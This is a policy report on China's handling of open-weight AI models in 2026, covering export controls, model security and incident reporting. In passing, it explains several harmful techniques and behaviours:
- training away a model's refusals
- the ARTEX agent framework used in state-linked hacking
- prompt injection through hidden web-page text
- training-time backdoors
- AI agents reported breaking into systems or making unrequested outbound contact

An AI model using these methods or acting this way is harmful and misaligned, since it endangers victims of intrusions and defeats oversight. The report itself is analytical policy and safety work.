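Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests, close abusers' accounts or correct the copies other people hold. In the second half of 2026, several Chinese developers tried to compensate by publishing weights later, weakening their models' hacking skills or keeping the weights to themselves. Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model still scored higher on hacking than any other open-weight model. The Commerce Ministry has drafted export controls on the strongest models, but the controls would probably let most open releases continue.

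### What a developer loses when it publishes weights

The refusals a model has learned come with its weights, but they are fairly easy to remove. A user collects harmful requests paired with helpful answers and trains the model on them until it complies. This takes far less computing power than building a model, because the model already learned subjects such as programming and chemistry in pre-training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes rules for releasing open models, warns that neither existing regulations nor built-in safeguards can contain the resulting risks.

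Developers also can't recall a faulty model. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro in April could keep using that version after the company released a safer one in August. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that deleting the official download would achieve little because copies would remain online. Correcting a flaw everywhere is even less realistic for Qwen, which has more than 100,000 derivatives.

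*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) includes a counterargument from an interview with a senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai). He said publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has that power, but it also has stronger models.

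Kimi K3's size makes it hard to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. But an attacker can rent servers, and one running copy might be enough to do serious harm, such as attacking a hospital.

### Hackers' use of DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used DeepSeek to attack more than 200 organisations. The campaign had run for 11 days and had targets in at least 14 countries, according to the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and US semiconductor and defence organisations.

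The group ran DeepSeek inside ARTEX, a program that turns a language model into a team of hacking agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX gives the model a command shell, a shared record of the agents' findings, and a planner that divides the intrusion into tasks. A human operator directed the agents in Mandarin. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a hacker typing by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

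The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike said the group had compromised about 140 targets, but that figure includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence. It confirmed that the hackers had gone further after getting in at nine organisations, for example by installing a backdoor or scanning the network.

CrowdStrike's findings, as reported, do not show whether Vapor Panda needed open weights. ARTEX can connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, or to any service with a compatible interface. Vapor Panda could therefore have used DeepSeek's hosted service, another company's servers or its own copy of the weights. It also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

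In another case, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker had used DeepSeek and Qwen through the developers' own interfaces, so the attacker clearly did not need the weights. The same attacker sent traffic for two US coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, through a third-party service to make it harder to trace. The security firm Deepwatch described intrusions in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which suspected Chinese state hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code, a closed US product, to carry out commands.

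These cases make hosted safeguards more urgent, since DeepSeek and Alibaba could have acted against at least one of the attackers. ARTEX's planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, which a provider might notice if they all came from one account. Better monitoring would protect people only until attackers switched to downloaded weights. Open release may not have been necessary for the attacks so far, but it limits what DeepSeek can do about later ones.

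ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw something after publishing it. Its developer took down the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

### The case for publishing weights

Outside testers such as CAISI can look for faults in open models without the developer's permission. However, what they find after release can only be used to warn users and improve later models, so outside testing would be more useful before the weights become public.

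Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A security team investigating an intrusion has to work with real attack code, which a hosted model may refuse to handle. A team that runs its own model can also keep sensitive evidence on its own machines.

Moonshot made a similar argument for publishing K3.1 Pro, which is good at finding and repairing software flaws. According to Colville, the company wanted to make cyber defences widely available instead of leaving them in a few closed systems. Anthropic, by contrast, gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. This gives the selected defenders a head start on attackers, but a small company or a poor country's government may never be selected. Publishing the weights gives everyone access on the same day, including attackers.

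Countries without leading developers can build on open models. Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Qwen, and Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, is based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore and Japan are rich, but running a large model also takes servers and engineers, so cheap hosted access or smaller open models may help poorer countries more. Cheung and Wang report that use of Chinese open models has grown quickly in Africa and Latin America.

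Open weights also spread power more widely, because a supplier cannot cut off a model that a customer runs itself. Customers may still come to depend on Chinese technology in other ways. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries adopting Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

Commercial interests affect both sides of the debate. Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, said openness brings the company fame and some business, and that Americans would not accept its hosted service without it. In the United States, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that a source close to the Trump administration said leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. These motives don't make the arguments wrong, but they are reasons to look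 for evidence from outside the companies.

### What developers now do before release

Chinese developers have started to treat publishing weights as a separate decision. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson described four examples in November 2026.

| Developer and model | Step taken | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems | Hosted first; weights later in August |
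| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed dangerous cyber data from training | Weights on 5 November |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Reduced cyber functions | November |
| Alibaba, latest flagship Qwen | Withheld the weights | Hosted only |

Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only through hosted services, which gave it time to watch how people used the model and tell organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Once the weights were public, anyone could use the model to look for the same weaknesses, so the warnings helped only organisations that had already fixed them.

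Z.ai planned two weeks between launch and publication, which was a short time to update systems. A cloud company can often update its own servers within days, but hospitals and factories may take months to update old equipment.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber functions, but Ding and Anderson give no scores from before and after the change, so the size of the reduction is unclear. A DeepSeek researcher told the World Internet Conference in November that open release could make safety problems worse and that his company was exploring limits on some capabilities.

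Alibaba's decision is the most effective of the four against misuse of downloaded weights, but safety may not have been the reason for it. The company had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who cared more about revenue from hosted access. An attacker can still misuse a hosted Qwen model, but Alibaba can monitor the service and close accounts.

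Ding and Anderson connect these steps with the government's proposed export controls. The timing only partly supports this. The Commerce Ministry published its draft on 16 October, after Z.ai had staged GLM-5.3's release. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 20 days after the draft but had probably chosen its training data before then. Both companies may still have been responding to earlier signals from the government, since the ministry was discussing limits on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July.

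### Did removing cyber data work on Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot reported that removing dangerous data cut K3.1 Pro's cyber performance by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on the company's internal cyber benchmark, against 33 for its predecessor. If both results come from the same benchmark, the score would have risen by about 57.5 points without the removal instead of 48, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

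The Moonshot team concluded that better general coding data had improved the model's cyber skills. This makes sense, because the same knowledge of how a program handles memory can help a model repair a flaw or exploit it. Removing instructions for attacks does not remove that knowledge. Removing dangerous material might work better in biology, where an attacker may need specific facts that are less useful for ordinary work, but K3.1 Pro's cyber score does not test this.

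Outside results also suggest that strong cyber abilities remained. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's cyber tests and refused none of the questions on safety grounds. On one important benchmark, it was three percentage points behind Claude Mythos 5. This doesn't show that the two are equally dangerous, because a single benchmark may not test long attacks, where Kimi K3 did much worse than the best US models.

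Tasks in technical benchmarks, like the exploit tasks CAISI gave GLM-5.2, often have no stated criminal purpose, so the lack of refusals is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that K3.1 Pro rarely helped with direct harmful requests.

The 9.5-point reduction may also shrink after release. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro could train it further on published attack code and restore some of what Moonshot left out. To measure how well the protection withstands further training, testers would have to try this and record how much data and computing power it took.

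Developers can also use machine unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, or design a model so that further training cannot easily undo its safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that critics think these methods either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but says it is far too early to dismiss them.

Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, called removing offensive cyber material from training a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. A September report by Z.ai and Concordia AI had also suggested filtering training data to make open models safer. Moonshot's results show that filtering can slow the growth of hacking ability, but also that a developer has to measure the ability that remains before publishing the weights.

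### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. China would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

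The table shows the entries that matter most for frontier models, based on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| High-performance agents used in those same sensitive settings | Ban |
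| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services | Ban |
| AI that helps find software flaws, if it meets set benchmarks | Licence |
| Weights, source code and other core technology of the largest or "world-leading" models | Licence |
| Advanced agent technology, such as planning and tool use | Licence |

Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* says the malicious-code entry also covers escaping sandboxes and self-replication. This makes it one of the few Chinese proposals that would attach a legal consequence to dangerous abilities. But it would ban only the export of such technology, so developers could still build and use it in China.

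A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compared these conditions with existing models.

| Condition | Chinese models that met it by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ computing operations in training | None; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen3.8 models |
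| "World-leading" ability, meaning a place in the global top ten | Depends on the ranking |

The ministry defines "world-leading" loosely. A model could qualify through its general performance, its skill at a particular task, how much people use it, its training efficiency or its safety. The ministry does not specify whose rankings count. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash might qualify because it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. A developer could also need a licence because its model ranked among the world's ten safest.

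Needing a licence would not necessarily delay a release. The ministry proposes "automatic licensing" for open releases and says companies could in most cases export as soon as they report. Technology already made public through open release or academic papers would be exempt. The table shows how the ministry would treat a restricted model, depending on how it reaches users abroad.

| How users abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
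|---|---|
| Through an interface, app or website | No export licence |
| Through a lightweight version on a device | No export licence |
| By downloading openly released weights | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| By receiving the weights under a commercial agreement | Ordinary licence |

The ministries took comments until 15 November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. However, under a temporary requirement in force since 16 October, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of it.

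Open releases continued in the first weeks of registration. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks later. Concordia AI called the controls "not the end of open weight" in a newsletter headline.

China has no established procedure for issuing automatic licences for technology. Those for imported goods usually take ten working days, according to Colville, and a similar wait for technology would be longer than the ministry's description suggests. It is unclear how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to a general model such as K3.1 Pro, which can find flaws but also writes ordinary software. If officials treated the model as banned technology, it would not qualify for an automatic licence, because these cover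 only restricted technology.

The exemption for public technology could also weaken the ban. ARTEX, which was developed in China, would probably fall outside the controls even if it met the thresholds for malicious code, because copies of its code are already public. ChinaTalk notes that developers might also hurry to publish large models before the rules take effect.

### Safety policy or protection of strategic technology?

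The Commerce Ministry presents the controls as safety policy. A spokesperson said criminals or other non-state groups could use AI that writes and modifies malicious code to attack critical systems, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. The ban on that technology fits this explanation, as does a separate proposal to ban exports of techniques that make pathogens more dangerous.

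Most of the other AI entries in the export controls fit the aim of preventing misuse less well. They cover chip design and large computing clusters, which are valuable to China's economy but do not directly help anyone misuse a model. The controls also leave access to hosted models unrestricted, although a foreign attacker could misuse one. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the controls are meant mainly to give Beijing leverage. Unrestricted hosted access fits that aim, because foreign customers who use a hosted model instead of running the weights themselves stay dependent on a Chinese provider.

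Registration for changes of ownership supports the same conclusion. ChinaTalk connects it with Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to a sale to Meta before the Chinese government had the deal reversed. That case was about who would own valuable technology.

The two purposes can overlap, since an official might want to keep a hacking tool from criminals and foreign governments for both reasons. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said protecting intellectual property is important to national security. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking groups in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets as Chinese models catch up with American ones.

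The controls' proposed requirements are better evidence of their purpose than the stated aims. A rule written for safety would require developers to test what a model can do and to delay releasing the weights if the results were bad. Under the ministry's draft, a very large model with weak safeguards could get an automatic licence, and none of the proposed conditions for large models depends on a test for misuse. The draft therefore seems mainly intended to protect strategic technology, though its entries on malicious code and pathogens have a narrower safety purpose.

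Requiring a licence for every release of a leading model could still become useful for safety, because officials could then delay a release without passing a new law. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke wrote that Beijing was not shutting off its open models but was making clear that it could. Lawfare's writers expect regulators to restrain very capable open models eventually, because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party.

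The United States has not solved this problem either. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that the US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect.

### Proposals for tiered governance

Several Chinese scholars want the rules for a model's release to depend on its risks. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a discussion China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026.

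| Tier | Rule for open release |
|---|---|
| Basic, general-purpose technology | File with regulators |
| Strategic and frontier technology | Pass a security assessment and comply with export controls |
| Core technology that affects national security | Do not publish, or publish only in a limited, strictly controlled way |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose published weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes that developers in all countries publish a model only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively.

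These proposals would treat Kimi K3.1 Pro very differently. Chen's scheme would probably require it to pass a security assessment as a frontier model. Huang's might ban its open release because it is good at finding software flaws. Under the Commerce Ministry's draft, it could get an automatic licence if officials treated it as a restricted model.

Huang's rule on computer systems may be too broad, because almost any strong coding model can find some software flaws, including those defenders want to repair. A workable limit would have to specify how much help is too much. It could depend, for example, on whether the model can complete an attack on a realistic network without a human expert, and whether it can still do so after testers have trained away its refusals. The second condition matters because a model that passes only with its safeguards in place may fail soon after release.

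The idea of tiers is no longer discussed only by academics. In late July an account run by the state broadcaster explained it to a general audience, and China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. President Xi urged the World AI Conference that month to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A tiered system would let the government keep encouraging open source for most models while holding back the few that could do the most damage. For now, Chinese developers decide for themselves whether to withhold a model's weights because of its dangerous abilities.

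## Protecting models and reporting incidents

A developer that withholds a model's weights must also protect them from theft. Little is public about how Chinese developers do this, so outsiders know more about a few old failures than about current protections. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours, but they don't have to tell the public.

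### What a developer has to protect

| Target | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Run the model without filters or monitoring, and train away its refusals |
| Training systems | Sabotage the training, or teach the model a hidden backdoor |
| User data | Read private chats, or use stolen access keys |
| Software components | Hide malicious code in a program that the developer installs |

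Weight theft matters even for a company that plans to publish its weights. During development, the company holds early versions that have not yet been trained to refuse any requests. A thief who copied GLM-5.3 while Z.ai offered it only as a hosted service could have used it to attack organisations before they fixed the flaws Z.ai was warning them about. A company may also decide not to publish after seeing its test results, but that decision helps only if nobody else already has a copy.

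Tampering could do more damage to an open-weight model than to a hosted one. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, it would remain in every downloaded copy.

The largest models are somewhat harder to steal because their weights take longer to copy. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which an intruder could copy in about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take 13 days, longer than Moonshot waited between launching K3 and publishing its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic to protect its weights. Such a limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

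### What outsiders know about Chinese developers' security

The 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies covers data and infrastructure security but does not show what any of them has put in place. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index adds only a little evidence, and none of its indicators deals specifically with protecting model weights from theft. The institute credited Z.ai with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents and some protection against threats from models it uses internally, but could not verify companies' claims.

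The access controls that DeepSeek built to contain its own agents might also slow a human intruder, but DeepSeek did not test them against theft.

A company has good reason to keep some security details private, since a full description would help attackers. It could still say whether outsiders have audited its defences, or what kind of attacker it expects those defences to stop.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported the exposure. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. These cases show that a developer can fail at basic security and that insiders can threaten training. Neither involved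 a known theft of model weights, and both are too old to show how well the companies protect their models now.

### The OpenClaw warnings

The way people use a model can also create security problems. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users install on a computer or rented server and connect to a model of their choice. It can then read messages, open files and run commands for them. It took its present name at the end of January 2026 and spread rapidly in China, where people call running it "farming lobsters".

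AI Safety in China describes three official warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the warning | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | The industry ministry's vulnerability database | "Relatively high security risks" in certain versions |
| Mid-March | CNCERT/CC, the cyber emergency centre | Prompt injection, misread instructions, malicious plugins and known software flaws |
| About a week later | Ministry of State Security | Use of the agent to spread misinformation |

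Attackers hijack agents through prompt injection. For example, a user might ask OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contains an invisible instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. If the agent cannot distinguish the page's text from the user's request, it may send them. Using a safer model reduces this risk, as does denying the agent access to the passwords.

CNCERT/CC followed its warning with separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove OpenClaw, and how to choose a cloud service for it. An industry alliance collected good practices from cloud providers and tested their security. Working through cloud providers makes sense because one provider can set safe defaults for thousands of customers, including many who would never read a guide.

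The first warning came about a week after the agent took its present name, which is fast for a government. The detailed warning about prompt injection came roughly five weeks later, when many people had already given the agent access to their files. It is hard to say how many without dated figures for Chinese installations. The warnings reached a wide audience. A People's Daily report on CNCERT/CC's warning was forwarded more than 100,000 times on WeChat, and the state security ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" drew over a million views on another social network, but these numbers don't measure how many users changed their settings.

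CAICT's tests in the first quarter of 2026 suggest that guidance for users was not enough. In the tests, agents running on personal devices rarely produced harmful content, but many still struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

### Did Qwen models send data to Alibaba?

In autumn 2026, Cohere Labs, an AI research group, found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next sometimes tried to contact the company's servers when other people were running it. In fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, the model tried to upload a short line of text to an Alibaba server in Beijing, according to Colville. Cohere also confirmed earlier findings that the model tried to download files from an Alibaba server in Singapore without anyone asking it to.

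A model can send data only if the software around it runs the commands it writes. Cohere was running the model offline, so it observed only attempts to make contact. If a company's agents had internet access and completed a million tasks, the reported rate would mean fewer than ten attempted uploads. That is very few, but even one could matter if the text contained a password.

Other security firms reproduced the behaviour and thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate backdoor. Zenity Labs could not find a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, that made the model contact Singapore, and suggested that something had gone wrong in training. This is plausible, because a model whose training tasks repeatedly involved fetching files from a company server could learn to do so elsewhere. Vals AI, which evaluates models, found that many of the requests to Singapore involved hallucinations.

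None of the firms ruled out a backdoor. A well-hidden one might have a trigger so rare that testers would never come across it. Even without knowing the cause, users can protect themselves by letting an agent connect only to addresses they have approved.

### What companies must report to the authorities

The CAC issued China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including AI developers. Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), an interview with a CAC official, explains that prompt reports help the authorities limit the damage. The official cited similar duties in the United States, the European Union, Australia and India.

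To count as an incident, an event must harm a network, an information system or its data, and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a software fault, human error or a natural disaster. Companies must report incidents at or above "relatively major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of an incident affecting the personal information of more than 1 million people.

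The deadlines in the table come from the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

| Who has the incident | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The responsible department and the police | 1 hour |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
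| Other operators, including most AI developers | The provincial CAC | 4 hours |

Mondaq's *China Releases Final Measures on Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* notes that a draft had given ordinary operators only one hour to report an incident. For incidents at the two highest severity levels, the provincial office must inform the national CAC within another hour, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025). The national CAC could therefore learn of such an incident within five hours of the developer discovering it.

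A company that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and send the rest within 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it must submit a full analysis, including the cause, the damage and who was responsible. Late or false reports that lead to significant harm bring heavier penalties, while a company that responded properly may receive a lighter penalty or none.

Lawyers disagree about whether the reporting deadlines cover smaller incidents. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* argues that they apply at every level of severity. The translated text limits them to the three higher levels, and Mayer Brown and Mondaq agree.

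The measures are better suited to ordinary cybersecurity incidents than to some dangers specific to AI. The examples below are invented, and the answers are based on the general definition, not on an official ruling.

| Incident at a Chinese developer | Would it have to report? |
|---|---|
| Hackers steal the personal data of 2 million users | Yes |
| An agent crashes an internal training platform for an hour | Probably not, unless the losses are serious |
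| Someone copies unreleased weights | Depends on how officials judge the harm |
| An agent breaks into a foreign company's servers | Unclear, because the damaged network is not the developer's own |
| A tester gets useful weapons advice from the model | Probably not, because no network or data is harmed |

A TC260 guide to AI emergencies, also from September 2025, is slightly broader. It covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and its examples include an AI system that shares hacking techniques. Concordia AI reports that the guide tells companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, hold drills and prepare to suspend a service. The guide does not mention loss of control or weapons misuse, so a developer could follow it closely and still have no plan for an agent that resists shutdown.

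The measures do not require anyone to inform the public. Colville also says that public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. The Trivium China Podcast took China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would restrict information after a major AI incident. Chinese authorities do sometimes publicise AI dangers quickly, as they did with the OpenClaw warnings. But no Chinese developer had built OpenClaw, so the warnings are weak evidence of what officials would do if DeepSeek or Alibaba caused a serious incident.

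### Vulnerability rules and Z.ai's public ledger

Separate rules cover vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can exploit. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product generally cannot publish it until the maker has a fix. They also cannot share unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

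In many countries, it is normal to wait for a fix before publishing a flaw, because early publication helps attackers. But the two-day deadline means Chinese officials can learn of a flaw while it is still open to attack. The limit on sharing details abroad also matters more as AI models find more flaws. If a Chinese model discovered a flaw in a widely used American program, the model's developer could tell the program's American maker but not a foreign government's testing institute.

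Z.ai's experience shows how these rules can affect disclosure. The company kept a public ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, and said it listed only flaws that were already public. It later removed the ledger and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as evidence that companies can disclose only as much as the government lets them, but he cites no order to remove the ledger.

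People can still learn about individual flaws from state databases. But the ledger also showed outsiders which flaws GLM-5.3 had found, which gave them some evidence of how dangerous the model might be. That evidence would be harder to collect from a database that did not record which model found each flaw.

### Disclosure in the United States

Public disclosure is largely voluntary in the United States too. Colville writes that there is no comprehensive federal requirement for it. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, not to the public. The main difference from China is what companies have chosen to publish. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

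Voluntary disclosure by developers has limits. Hugging Face revealed OpenAI's intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, so victims are an important check on developers. Colville argues that victims are a less reliable source in China, where serious incidents go to the authorities. But a foreign company could speak freely if a Chinese AI agent broke into its systems.

Chinese developers have described their agents' misconduct mainly in technical papers. Companies choose when to publish these papers and usually cover problems they have already dealt with, so the papers cannot serve as warnings to other organisations during an incident.

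### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, and that he wanted to discuss risks such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups. In the same interview, reported in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), he blamed the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's management, "not a group of agents".

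Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their summit on 25 September. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

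The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an agent from a Chinese developer got into an American power company's network while looking for an answer to a test, American officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese state. Beijing could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help the company remove the agent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, called a hotline a step in the right direction but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. Even experts with full access to Qwen's weights could not completely rule out a backdoor.

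The U.S. and Chinese governments haven't said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also haven't said whether a stolen model would count as an incident. Each government can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. Under China's four-hour rule, Beijing might learn of an incident quickly if the developer considered it reportable, while Washington might have to rely on a company choosing to report it.

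On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

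United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) describes the September talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first round of the dialogue and gives 27 November as the date of the next. As of early December, it was unclear whether that meeting had taken place or whether either side could yet use the channel.

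## Money, computing power and incentives for safety work

By mid-2026, Chinese institutions were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier AI safety, up from a couple a month in 2023. Much of this research comes from universities and state-backed institutes, which have no evident power to delay a company's release. Developers have weaker reasons to do safety work, since no binding rule requires them to test for dangerous capabilities and their rivals launch new flagship models almost every month. A shortage of chips does not explain why basic tests are missing, though some in the industry also blame US chip controls.

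### Why independent groups have little money

ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, a figure that could pass $1 billion within about a year. It gives no total for China but reports that independent safety work there has almost no funding.

China has more than 500 billionaires, so the obstacle to charitable funding is mostly legal and political. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. Many Chinese non-profits had received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but within a few years they were raising about the same share at home.

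An American foundation that wanted to pay five researchers in Beijing to study loss of control would therefore need a partner acceptable to the government. ChinaTalk doubts that the government would allow foreign funding on a large scale, even if it fully accepted the case for the research.

Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American total. Relying on corporate donors probably makes unusual causes harder to fund, because companies have to stay on good terms with their regulators. Most Chinese giving goes to established causes such as health and education.

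That leaves the state, whose main institutions in this field, including CAICT and TC260, all have other jobs, so safety has to compete for money and staff. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to specialising in safety. It has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the Chinese papers in Concordia AI's database, but it also builds its own models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, which gives the laboratory's research a direct route into official guidance. But Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's unreleased models.

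ChinaTalk worries most that a state-led field gives researchers few places to study a risk before officials consider it important. Much early Western work on AI safety began in small non-profits that neither governments nor companies took seriously.

### Growth in research and staff

Chinese universities do much of the AI safety work that non-profits do in the West. In July 2026 Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub modelled partly on centres in London and Berkeley, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Nathan Goes to China*. Its host, Nathan Labenz, attended the launch.

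The paper counts come from Concordia AI. The average number of Chinese safety papers per month rose from 11 to 26 in about a year, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, which covers a review ending in June 2025. The figure of 50 to 60 a year later means output roughly doubled again. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce anywhere from 50 to a few hundred a month, so China's output could be about level with theirs or several times smaller.

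The topics of safety research have changed too. An earlier review by Concordia AI found that research on interpreting frontier models was more limited than other kinds. By 2026, Chinese teams were publishing on interpretability, deception and evaluation awareness, and their work often closely paralleled Western papers.

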